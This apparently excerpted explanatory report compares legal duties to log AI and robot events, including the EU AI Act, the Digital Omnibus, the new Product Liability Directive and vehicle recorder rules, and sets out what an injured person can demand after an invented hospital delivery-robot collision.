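The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

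The company that develops the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company handbook, gives the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

These logs may not be enough to trace responsibility. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that typical logs cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures happen because people are unsure who should check the system or step in. The 02:10 collision was a failure of this kind.

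An AI system in a robot counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the robot needs assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. The Act therefore would not cover a robot like the one in the invented case, whose planner follows fixed rules.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed the plan

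The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the European Union's AI Act. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from the products to which those duties apply directly. Only a few articles of the Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and they do not include the logging articles.

The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. It must draw on a list that includes automatic logs, the maker's duty to keep them, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Under the AI Act, a company normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died.

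Lawmakers justified the move as simplification. A single set of rules is easier to follow and makes inspection easier. According to the law firm Cooley, AI safety components in machinery could otherwise have faced two sets of obligations. For example, the maker of a learning robot would have had to keep records of safety decisions for one year under the Machinery Regulation and event logs for at least six months under the AI Act, and the two laws word the required contents differently.

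ETUC disagrees. In Social Europe, it imagines a forklift with AI braking that fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record exists to show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system failed. ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over, and that workers should not have to wait until August 2028. It accepts that makers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but argues that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

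The article overstates the gap when it says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the Regulation will require a learning safety system to record its decisions and an outside body to assess the system. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full while the AI ones are missing. Machinery would have waited just as long for the AI duties if it had not been moved, because the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for AI in all the other products.

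The objection is stronger for the period after the wait ends. The Commission's list leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, which include keeping logs for six months and telling workers before high-risk AI comes into their workplace. The Machinery Regulation mainly places duties on makers and sellers, so deployers' duties have no obvious place in it. Unless other laws fill the gap, a warehouse that runs AI forklifts will have no log-keeping duty of its own under either regime. In ETUC's example, even a perfect decision log would go only to a national authority, so the driver and the safety representative could not read it.

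### When a court orders the maker to hand over its data

Injured people have better access to records through the courts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products supplied that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The old directive, from 1985, still applies to anything supplied earlier. It requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and has no disclosure rule.

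Under the new directive, a case about a robot would go like this:

1. The injured person sues the maker, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU, and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At her request, the court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.
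3. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. If the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

The second step could matter a lot in a robot case, because without it a maker could hand over hundreds of gigabytes of raw messages and leave the visitor to pay an expert to decode them.

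A product is also presumed defective, even if no one withheld evidence, when the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in a protected enclosed zone, to have devices that detect people nearby, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A hospital corridor is not an enclosed zone, and a robot that reverses without a rear sensor cannot detect someone behind it. For a robot sold after 20 January 2027, the visitor could use the specification alone to argue that the robot breaks this rule.

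The maker's best defence would be that the hospital had switched off the automatic stop, but under the directive a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. A contract cannot exclude that liability either. Her own carelessness can reduce it, for example if she walked into the robot's path while looking at her phone.

The disclosure rule has two weak points. First, it covers only evidence that the defendant has, and in the invented case the hospital holds the recording. If the visitor sues the maker, the maker can truthfully say it has no copy, and she can get one through the court only if national law lets it order the hospital to produce the recording. Second, the presumption applies when a defendant withholds a record but not when it never made one, which gives a cautious maker a reason to record less. A court can still presume a defect if technical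 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, but that is harder than showing that the defendant withheld a record.

The required retention periods are also shorter than the time limit for suing. An injured person normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The decision data of a learning robot can be deleted after one year, and AI Act logs after six months. Someone who sues in the second year may find that the maker has legally deleted the best evidence.

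### What road vehicles already have to record

The rules for cars are older and much more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. The car has to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. This record can show whether the person or the software was driving, which is usually the first thing people dispute, but not why the software braked.

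A separate UN regulation, No. 160, standardises the event data recorder, which saves values such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. Makers of delivery robots have no equivalent list of what to save, and the draft standard for the ethical black box is voluntary.

The US has gone furthest in requiring crash reports. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports under this order. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash if, for example, somebody died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling. The agency publishes much of the data, so outsiders can compare companies. The order covers vehicles built for public roads, so it normally excludes hospital and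 pavement robots, and nobody publishes comparable figures for those.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with the aim of reducing risk rather than assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for the companies behind these vehicles to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The Act applies only to road vehicles, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

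Since 1 January 2026, China's national standard GB 44497-2024 has required new models of cars with automated driving to have a recorder. For robots, the closest texts are the identity codes for humanoids and the industry ministry's draft ethics standard, which deals more with consent and deletion than with accident evidence. No binding Chinese rule seems to specify what a delivery robot must record.

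Cars got these rules first partly because they kill many people and already need official approval. A slow delivery robot does far less damage, so copying the whole system would be excessive. But the five-day report would be easy to adopt, since an operator needs only a form and a rule about which injuries to report.

### What a person struck by a delivery robot can demand

In the EU, the visitor's best first step is to ask the hospital for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The GDPR entitles her to a free copy without giving a reason, and the hospital normally has a month to reply. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could have a free first copy of dental records even though the patient wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist.

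The request should cover the pictures and laser scans that show her, even a blurred picture or a pair of legs that might not identify anyone on its own, because the hospital has already matched them to her complaint. She can also require the hospital to keep data about her that it would otherwise erase, if she needs it for a legal claim, so she should write before a seven-day deletion limit runs out. The request probably won't get her the planner's settings or the history of the automatic stop, because those are data about the robot.

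She can report the robot to the national authority that supervises machinery. For a robot supplied under the new Regulation, the authority can ask for the log of interventions, but she has no right to see it. To get the rest of the records, she has to sue. She could sue the hospital under national negligence law, which the new directive does not change, and the maker under product liability law. The 02:10 robot was in use before 9 December 2026, so she would have to prove its defect under the old rules.

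Nobody owes her an explanation as such. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and credit, and a collision is not such a decision.

In the US, people have no general right to a copy of their data. California's privacy law gives them this right against larger for-profit businesses, but not against non-profits, which include many hospitals. Several states have laws for pavement delivery robots that help people find out whose robot it is. Florida, for example, requires the robot to display a number and the operator's name and contact details, and requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance. These laws do not cover robots inside hospitals.

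Once she sues, though, an American claimant can usually get more evidence than a European one. Her lawyer can demand the recording, the maintenance records and internal emails, and can question the facilities manager under oath. The lawyer can also subpoena a company the claimant has not sued, so the maker could not refuse on the grounds that the hospital has the file.

In US federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The EU presumption requires no such finding. Some state courts are stricter than federal courts with companies that lose data. The duty to preserve evidence generally starts when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so her first letter should give the time and place of the injury and ask the hospital to keep everything the robot recorded that night.

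If she has only a bruised ankle, she may never get to court in either place, because an expert who can read a robot's log would probably cost more than she could recover. In the EU, she can still get the pictures of herself for the cost of sending a letter. In the US, unless the injury is serious enough to interest a lawyer, she mostly depends on what the hospital or its insurer decides to tell her.
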